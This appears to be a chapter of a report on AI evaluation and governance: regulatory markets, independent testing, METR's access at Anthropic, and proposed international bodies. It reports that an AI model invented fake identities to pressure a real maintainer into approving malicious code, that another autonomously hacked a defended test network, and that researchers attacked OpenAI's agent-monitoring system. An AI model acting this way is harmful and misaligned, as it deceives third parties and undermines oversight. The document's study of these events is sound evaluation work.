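2. Private regulators apply for a licence by showing that their methods can achieve it.
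3. Every developer that the law covers has to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but may choose which one.
4. The government checks the private regulators and withdraws the licences of those that fail.

The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and their fees would attract money and talent that a government laboratory could not. An earlier paper, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), explains that such markets differ from self-regulation because the government, not the regulated company, decides what outcomes regulation must achieve. Hadfield and Clark do not expect these markets to work in all circumstances. They note that Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who had long wanted to leave AI regulation to industry, came to support a market in AI testing companies.

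Developers may choose the most lenient regulator. Suppose a private regulator's licence is worth $60 million in future business, of which Heron accounts for $20 million, and Heron will leave if it gets a bad result. An honest report of a bad result would leave the regulator with $40 million, while a lenient report would preserve the full $60 million unless the government noticed and withdrew the licence. Leniency is therefore more profitable if the government catches it less than a third of the time. To catch it more often than that, officials would have to repeat many of the tests themselves, and the reason for the scheme was that they lacked the experts to do so.

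Governments can reduce this danger by not letting companies choose their own evaluators. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo and three other economists worked with the state's regulator to assign auditors to some factories at random, pay them from a common fund and recheck a sample of their readings. In results published in 2013, these auditors were much less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment is encouraging for AI, but remeasuring smoke is much easier than settling whether a model is dangerous. Random assignment also achieves less if only two or three organisations are good enough to do the work.

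Insurers could also strengthen regulatory markets, which *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) treats as one possible structure in which other ways of measuring and pricing risk could operate. An insurer that must pay for accidents wants accurate evaluations, even if the developer would prefer flattering ones.

### Testing without permission

Blumenthal opened the 2023 hearing by proposing that the law require companies to test their systems, disclose known risks and give independent researchers access. Congress passed no such law. Most researchers could study closed models only as ordinary customers, and companies' terms of service often forbade attempts to defeat the safeguards. A company that disliked a researcher's work could close their account. The image company Midjourney did this to Reid Southen, an artist who had worked with Marcus to show that its software could reproduce scenes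 from well-known films.

In March 2024 a group led by Shayne Longpre, a researcher at MIT, proposed two protections for people who test companies' models in good faith and report flaws responsibly. Companies would promise not to sue these testers, under a legal safe harbour, and would not suspend their accounts, under a technical safe harbour. More than 100 researchers and others signed a letter in support.

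Companies could reasonably object that a criminal might pose as a researcher. Longpre's group suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vet applicants, so that a company would not have to admit everyone but could not exclude its critics. Researchers also asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption from the law against bypassing digital locks. The office recommended against it in October 2024, reasoning that the obstacles came mainly from the companies' control of their own platforms. If the office was right, only the companies, or a law that binds them, can remove those obstacles.

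These protections help most after release, when thousands of people can try attacks that a small team would not think of. They do not provide the pre-release access that Marcus wanted.

### The British and American institutes

Governments began testing models themselves in 2023. Britain set up a taskforce on frontier AI that year and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, at the Bletchley summit. The United States announced its own institute in the same week and placed it inside NIST.

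In February 2025 British ministers renamed their AI institute the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which became industry's main contact for voluntary testing and also assesses foreign models. The British change narrowed the range of harms that public testers look for. Marcus had told the senators that scientists should study how a model's training data might shift its users' political opinions, but a security institute has little reason to do that.

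Neither the American nor the British institute started with the power to make a developer hand over a model or to block a release. The American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 to examine their models before and after release. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the British institute as a research organisation within a government department. A developer that refuses to cooperate with either institute may face embarrassment, but it breaks no law that the institute can enforce.

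Cooperation has nevertheless given the British institute access that an ordinary customer could not get. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes tests of three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off. The institute had built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberate way in. The network is part of a series on which the institute consulted the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cybersecurity agency.

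In Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs without human help. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The 12 successes do not prove that GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeds, because a model that succeeded 78% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of 12 in a row, but the difference between 78% and 100% hardly matters to anyone who has to defend a network.

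The conditions of the test matter more than the number of runs. No security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. The safeguards were also off, so the result provides little evidence of what a member of the public could do with the released version. It is a good measure of what someone could do after stealing the weights or getting around the safeguards.

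This evaluation was independent on most of Heron's five decisions. A public body chose the test, paid its own staff and published the result along with its flaws. The evaluation was weak on the last decision, because the public could already use the model and the institute had no power to withdraw it. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that the National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. That advice is useful, but it leaves the work to the organisations that could be attacked.

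Government testing can also endanger outsiders. Anthropic says its model Claude Mythos 5 invented fake identities during another of the institute's tests and used them to press a real software maintainer to approve malicious code. The institute has found no evidence that this caused harm. Anyone who tests a model that can act on the internet has to contain it, and both government laboratories and companies can fail to do so.

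### METR inside Anthropic

METR is a nonprofit evaluator in Berkeley, California. Its November 2026 assessment of how fast Anthropic's models were improving is one of the best examples so far of private evaluation with deep access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of 2.5 full-time employees for eleven weeks. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data.

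They wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. In their main calculation, which used an index combining many benchmark scores, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR put the overall figure at about two, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up.

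METR's access allowed it to compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the difference. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the unpublished version, it gave a central estimate just under two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public sentence was defensible, but someone who read only that sentence would have thought Anthropic was further from a twofold speed-up than it was.

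The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at that kind of speed-up. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, though the timing does not show that METR's review prompted the announcement.

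Readers cannot check most of this for themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company's reason was that the material could help other developers go faster. This is a serious concern, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would intensify the race that Anthropic says it fears, but it is also a convenient reason for a company with commercial secrets. METR could tell readers where a redaction mattered, but it acknowledged that they had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

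Anthropic could also narrow the inquiry. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety research and making models more capable. METR had reached no conclusion on this, so nobody outside Anthropic knows the split, which bears directly on how seriously the company takes safety.

### Can a guest be a watchdog?

In October 2026 Anthropic extended METR's access. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access like that of Anthropic's own employees, and that METR would publish its assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team's six members would have company equipment and office space. Anthropic says that it cannot veto what they publish and can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legal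 advice and the design of its models. As written, these terms are a clear improvement on Anthropic's earlier right to redact anything non-public, but how much they help in practice depends on how broadly the company interprets "the design of its models".

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because bank examiners work for the government and a bank cannot remove them, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands. Gyges also argues that free use of a company's models is a form of payment, since that is what the company sells.

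METR's reviews of Anthropic offer some evidence that an outside evaluator will criticize the company whose work it reviews. METR (2026), published in May, found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion. The company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since. METR (2025), a review of a report on sabotage by AI models, judged Anthropic's redactions justified on balance.

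Money is less of a weakness than Gyges suggests. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it is unlikely to soften its findings in exchange for free computing. Access is a greater weakness, since METR itself pointed out that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Gyges's argument therefore holds even if everyone at METR is honest, because the arrangement does not protect them from losing access for reporting honestly. A law that required developers to admit qualified evaluators would provide that protection, as would a contract that a developer could not cancel after a bad report.

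Companies have one good reason to keep evaluators out, which is that each extra organisation with access to secret models is another target for thieves. In 2026 attackers stole a METR key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they got nothing sensitive. A law that compelled access would also have to set security standards for evaluators.

Evaluators without legal powers can still do a lot of good when a company wants to know its own weaknesses. In October 2026, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another research group, reported on three weeks spent attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. They found several weaknesses that nobody had described before. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected the working system, but METR has not verified the fixes.

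### Cantwell's plan for federal testing

On 7 October 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a six-point framework that would make testing compulsory. According to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), NIST would set safety standards for frontier models, including open-source ones, and update them as the risks changed. Government and outside groups would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm that developers met the standards. Developers would also have to disclose risks and report serious incidents.

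Continuous testing would catch changes that a single test before release misses, but it would need far more staff than either METR or the British institute has used for any one assessment. A committee aide suggested dividing the work by subject. Officials with national security expertise would test whether a model could help design a biological or nuclear weapon. Outside groups might test whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments.

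That division makes good use of what each side knows. It resembles Marcus's plan, except that the government would set the standards and testers would not need an invitation from the developer. It also partly answers Blumenthal's warning, because NIST would not have to employ every expert itself. But NIST would still need enough scientists of its own to notice when an outside group does poor work.

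The framework does not specify the penalties for a developer whose model fails. The aide said these would be negotiated later and could be civil or criminal. Cantwell had earlier co-sponsored a much milder bill, from the Republican senator Todd Young, that would establish NIST's AI centre in law and direct it to develop voluntary testing standards. Her party takes control of the Senate in January 2027, and she could again chair the committee, which may allow her to push the stronger plan. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs it now, wants a role for "independent judges" of AI safety. The two parties may therefore agree on outside testers well before they agree on penalties for failing a test.

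## International bodies proposed for AI

A federal testing programme like Cantwell's could cover models sold in the United States, but American officials have no authority to enter a laboratory in Beijing or Paris. In 2023 several groups proposed international bodies to fill this gap, and most of the proposals borrowed from three existing institutions.

| Existing body | What it does | What an AI version would do |
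|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Assesses published research for governments | Report regularly on what AI can do and what harm it might cause |
| CERN, the European particle physics laboratory | Runs research on equipment that its member states pay for together | Give scientists shared computers and models |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Inspects civilian nuclear sites to verify that countries are not diverting material to weapons | Inspect the developers of the most powerful models |

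### A panel to assess the science

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who then ran the developer Inflection, and Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, called for an international panel on AI in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (2023). Experts would lead the panel, which would gather existing research instead of doing its own, according to Global Relay's *Global debate on AI regulation gathers pace with call for international panel*. Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) repeated the call eight days later, on 27 October, in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic was a co-author, so the heads of two leading developers were now asking for a panel that would assess models like their own.

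*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure that gives the IPCC its authority. For a recent assessment, 234 scientists from 66 countries drew on 14,000 papers. Government representatives review and approve key documents line by line, which makes it hard for their governments to dismiss the text later. Any changes they make must agree with the underlying scientific report.

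AI has no body of research comparable to the one the IPCC assesses, and companies keep much of the best evidence private. IAPS's *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks* adds that AI's effects are harder to measure and predict than those of climate change, and more closely tied to national interests. The IPCC is also slow, publishing the physical science volumes of its last two assessments in 2013 and 2021. On that schedule, an AI panel that reported on GPT-4 in 2023 would next report in 2031. Ho and colleagues suggest that less formal panels could respond faster, but governments would find their conclusions easier to ignore.

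An assessment does not restrain anyone by itself, but it may have to come before regulation. In *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*, Mulgan, Malone and colleagues presented their proposed fact-gathering body as a necessary condition for more serious regulation later.

### A shared laboratory

CERN's member states share accelerators that few of them could afford alone. Gary Marcus proposed a CERN for AI in 2017. In *A CERN for AI*, published in October 2023, he welcomed support from Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others for much of his programme, including international governance and more money for safety research.

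People used the CERN comparison for two different projects. In the first, governments would build the most powerful models together so that companies no longer had to race. *The world's very big AI test* (Wright, 2023) describes an April 2023 Financial Times article that suggested moving some AI research to an intergovernmental organisation to remove the profit motive. In the second, the laboratory would study only safety. The AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues describe would have its own engineers and large computers, and would recruit leading researchers to make models more reliable and harder to misuse.

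CERN owns its accelerators, whereas a safety laboratory would depend on models that belong to companies. The companies would worry about theft, and some findings could help people build dangerous systems. The laboratory might also draw safety researchers away from the developers, where they can influence how a model is trained. Ho and colleagues suggest researchers could hold posts at both.

They also point out that much of the work doesn't need secret models. Researchers can develop tests by sending questions to a model on the developer's servers. They need the weights to study a model's inner workings, but an older model may be enough for that. This argument has become stronger since 2023 because the best open-weight models are now only months behind the closed ones. A shared laboratory could start studying them without any company's permission.

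A joint project to build frontier models would be much harder to set up. The leading countries and companies would have to give up an advantage, and the project would concentrate power in one organisation, when critics of licensing already feared that a few organisations would hold too much of it.

### Inspectors for AI

In April 2023 Marcus and Anka Reuel, a researcher at Stanford, called in The Economist for a neutral, non-profit International Agency for AI. According to the extract in Communications of the ACM, they wanted governments, large technology companies, non-profits and academics to guide it. They suggested two possible models, the IAEA and, as a softer alternative, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that sets minimum standards for air safety.

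Altman told the senators on 16 May that he supported Marcus's idea of an international agency. On 22 May, he and two OpenAI co-founders published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). Superintelligence was their name for future systems far more capable than any that existed. They proposed an international authority to oversee every project above a threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether systems met safety standards and restrict their release. Companies would adopt parts of this voluntarily first, and individual countries could then put it into law.

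OpenAI wanted no licences or audits of this kind for systems below the threshold. It judged the risks of existing systems to be in line with those of other internet technologies, so this agency, like the licence Altman described to the Senate, would probably not have applied to GPT-4.

Reason Foundation's *An international AI regulatory agency would threaten free speech, politicize AI* objected to Marcus and Reuel's plan, warning that a powerful government could monitor how people used AI and punish unapproved uses. That danger is real if inspectors watch users, but much smaller if they visit only a few large developers. OpenAI also wanted individual countries to decide what an AI may say.

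The nuclear comparison has more serious problems:

- **What inspectors can count.** Uranium is physical, and a thief who takes it leaves less behind. A thief can copy a model's weights without removing anything. Chips are the closest equivalent to uranium, because two owners cannot hold the same chip, but counting them shows only what a country could train.
- **Whom they inspect.** Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, the IAEA verifies the declarations of countries without nuclear weapons. AI inspectors would have to start with the leading countries, which have the most secrets to protect.
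- **Who acts on a violation.** The IAEA refers violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto.
- **What countries get in return.** Cosmos' *Redlining the robots* suggests a bargain in which the leading countries share AI technology with others that accept controls. Ordinary reactor fuel cannot be used directly in a bomb, but the same AI model might help both a hospital and a hacker.

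Even the IAEA has struggled. Quartz's *OpenAI sees the IAEA as the future model* reports that North Korea left the agency in 1994 and that budget cuts later made it hard for the agency to keep up with inspections.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, looked for a way to enforce common rules without sending international inspectors into the leading laboratories. Their plan, published in August, has five steps:

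1. A group of states founds an International AI Organization, which sets minimum safety standards with help from national regulators, companies and academics.
2. Each member writes the standards into its own law. It might license developers, large data centres and any model trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, a threshold that members would adjust over time.
3. The organisation audits each country, checking that its laws meet the standards and that its regulator can enforce them. Countries that pass receive a certificate.
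4. Members ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries. They also stop exporting specialised chips and other AI inputs to those countries.
5. Members may make these trade bans a condition of certification, so a country that keeps trading with outsiders risks its own certificate.

Treaties are often hard to enforce because punishing a violator burdens the countries that do it, and each would rather leave it to the others. The fifth step makes the penalty apply by default, so countries would have to act together to avoid it.

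An outsider might join to protect its exports, as an example with invented numbers shows. A country exports $10 billion of AI-assisted goods a year at a 20% profit, or $2 billion. Meeting the standards would cost it $300 million a year. If members buy 10% of those exports, a ban costs it $200 million in profit, so it stays out. If they buy 40%, the ban costs $800 million, so it joins. The break-even point is 15%. Each country that joins raises the share of exports that the remaining outsiders would lose to a ban, and losing access to chips adds to the pressure. But Trager and colleagues concede that the departure of a few key markets could set off a chain of exits.

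Trager and colleagues model their proposal on aviation. ICAO audits countries, and the United States can ban the airlines of a country that falls short. Accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Much of this improvement came from better aircraft, so it is weak evidence that the audits work. Trager and colleagues also cite the Financial Action Task Force, which audits countries' laws against money laundering. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% by 2022, but they admit that trends in money laundering itself are hard to assess. These cases show that outside pressure can get countries to adopt rules, but provide much less evidence about whether those rules reduce harm.

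Trade bans would also be harder to apply to AI than to aircraft. An airliner has to land where officials can see it, but customs officers cannot tell whether a factory used an uncertified model to design a car part, nor can they stop people from downloading published weights. The ban on exporting chips is more practical because chips are physical and few countries control their supply, but those countries would have to take part.

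Trade law is probably a smaller obstacle because it allows restrictions for safety and national security, though the World Trade Organization might ask whether a ban was necessary. The plan also leaves out AI that governments build for their armed forces and intelligence services, so a certified country could still run a dangerous military project.

### A vote, an adviser's seat or an inspection

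The five proposals gave outsiders very different roles, and some hardly described them.

| Proposal | Companies | Independent scientists | States without frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus and Reuel, April | Help guide the agency | Help guide the agency | Take part with other governments |
| OpenAI, May | Follow the rules voluntarily at first, then face inspection | No defined role | No defined role, though people everywhere should help set limits on AI |
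| Ho and colleagues, July | Provide models and expertise | Write assessments and do safety research | Help govern the assessment body, and get help with rules and access to AI |
| Trager and colleagues, August | Help write standards, and obtain national licences | Seats on the board | Seats on the board, and low-cost monitoring of their companies on request |
| Suleyman and colleagues, October | Have their models' abilities assessed | Lead the panel | Receive its findings |

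Only Marcus and Reuel's proposal had no author from an AI developer or a company closely tied to one. Google DeepMind and OpenAI staff co-wrote the July paper, and two Microsoft employees co-wrote the August one. These affiliations show how much the industry shaped the options, but they do not discredit the plans, some of which would have subjected their writers' employers to inspections.

Companies hold most of the expertise, which gives them a good claim to be heard but not necessarily to vote. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, divides its assembly into environmental, social and economic chambers with equal voting power. If an AI body similarly gave companies a third of the votes and decided by simple majority, companies that voted together would need just over a quarter of the remaining votes to win. If decisions required more than two-thirds of the votes, the companies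 could block any of them.

Companies should advise on standards, in public where security allows, but not vote on rules they will have to follow. INPO treats nuclear operators this way. On a scientific panel, company researchers could submit evidence and correct errors, but not approve the conclusions. A vote might be reasonable only in a shared laboratory, because companies that lend it their models would want a say in how it uses them, and the laboratory would not decide whether they may sell anything.

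The IAEA reserves board seats for the ten countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and Trager and colleagues suggest something similar for AI so that the leading countries will take part. Countries without frontier developers still need enough seats to influence decisions, since a biological attack or a computer virus may reach them first.

### What governments built after Bletchley

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The Bletchley Declaration set no binding rules, but participants commissioned a scientific report, and Rishi Sunak, Britain's prime minister, announced an advisory panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, opposed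 the idea of such a panel in *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*.

The result is now the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025, and the latest full edition, with contributions from more than 100 experts, in February 2026. It comes out far more often than an IPCC assessment, partly because the writers have the final say over the text. Because governments do not endorse each line, they can more easily disown a finding they dislike.

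In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a second scientific body to assess AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and in February 2026 it appointed the panel's 40 members over American objections. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that the panel gives all countries the same evidence to work from, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). A separate Global Dialogue gives every country a voice in governing AI. The two scientific bodies may duplicate some work, but findings they agree on would be harder to dismiss than either report alone.

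Joint research is limited. In November 2024 several governments formed a network of their AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members compare methods and have run tests together, but they do not share a laboratory with its own large computers. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) had predicted this kind of outcome, with several overlapping institutions instead of one.

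No international body carries out inspections. The network has no right to enter a laboratory, neither scientific body can demand a company's records, and nobody certifies that a country's rules are good enough.

### The Paris Call and the UN's one-year request

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies as signatories and says others can still join. A version published the next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine governments, including Britain and Japan. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, although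 the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussions.

Developers promised to have ways to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use, which the eight White House promises of 2023 had not covered. Signatories will also publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a common format. But developers need only support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the French safety group CeSIA criticised the declaration as weak. Companies signed it alongside governments rather than only advising them, which may help to explain the cautious wording.

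The Call contains part of the certification plan. Signatories promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but no outside body checks whether a country's standards are adequate, and no country loses trade if they are not. The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) list verification among the areas that need immediate results, but the Canadian version omits the word.

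Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), participants also proposed regional pools of shared AI chips to help countries with little computing power of their own. Members would share equipment, as they do at CERN, but the aim is to widen access to AI as well as to study its safety.

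In 1944, 52 governments negotiated the convention that established ICAO in about a month, less time than Guterres's deadline allows. But they largely agreed on what they wanted from air travel, whereas governments do not agree on AI. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) notes that the White House's September accord relied mainly on self-regulation.

A smaller group could begin without Washington. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack thought a few major players would be enough to start certifying one another. Japan and the Netherlands, which both restricted exports of chip-making technology in 2023, have signed the Paris Call. Its supporters therefore already include two countries that could withhold valuable technology, though neither has agreed to do so for this purpose.
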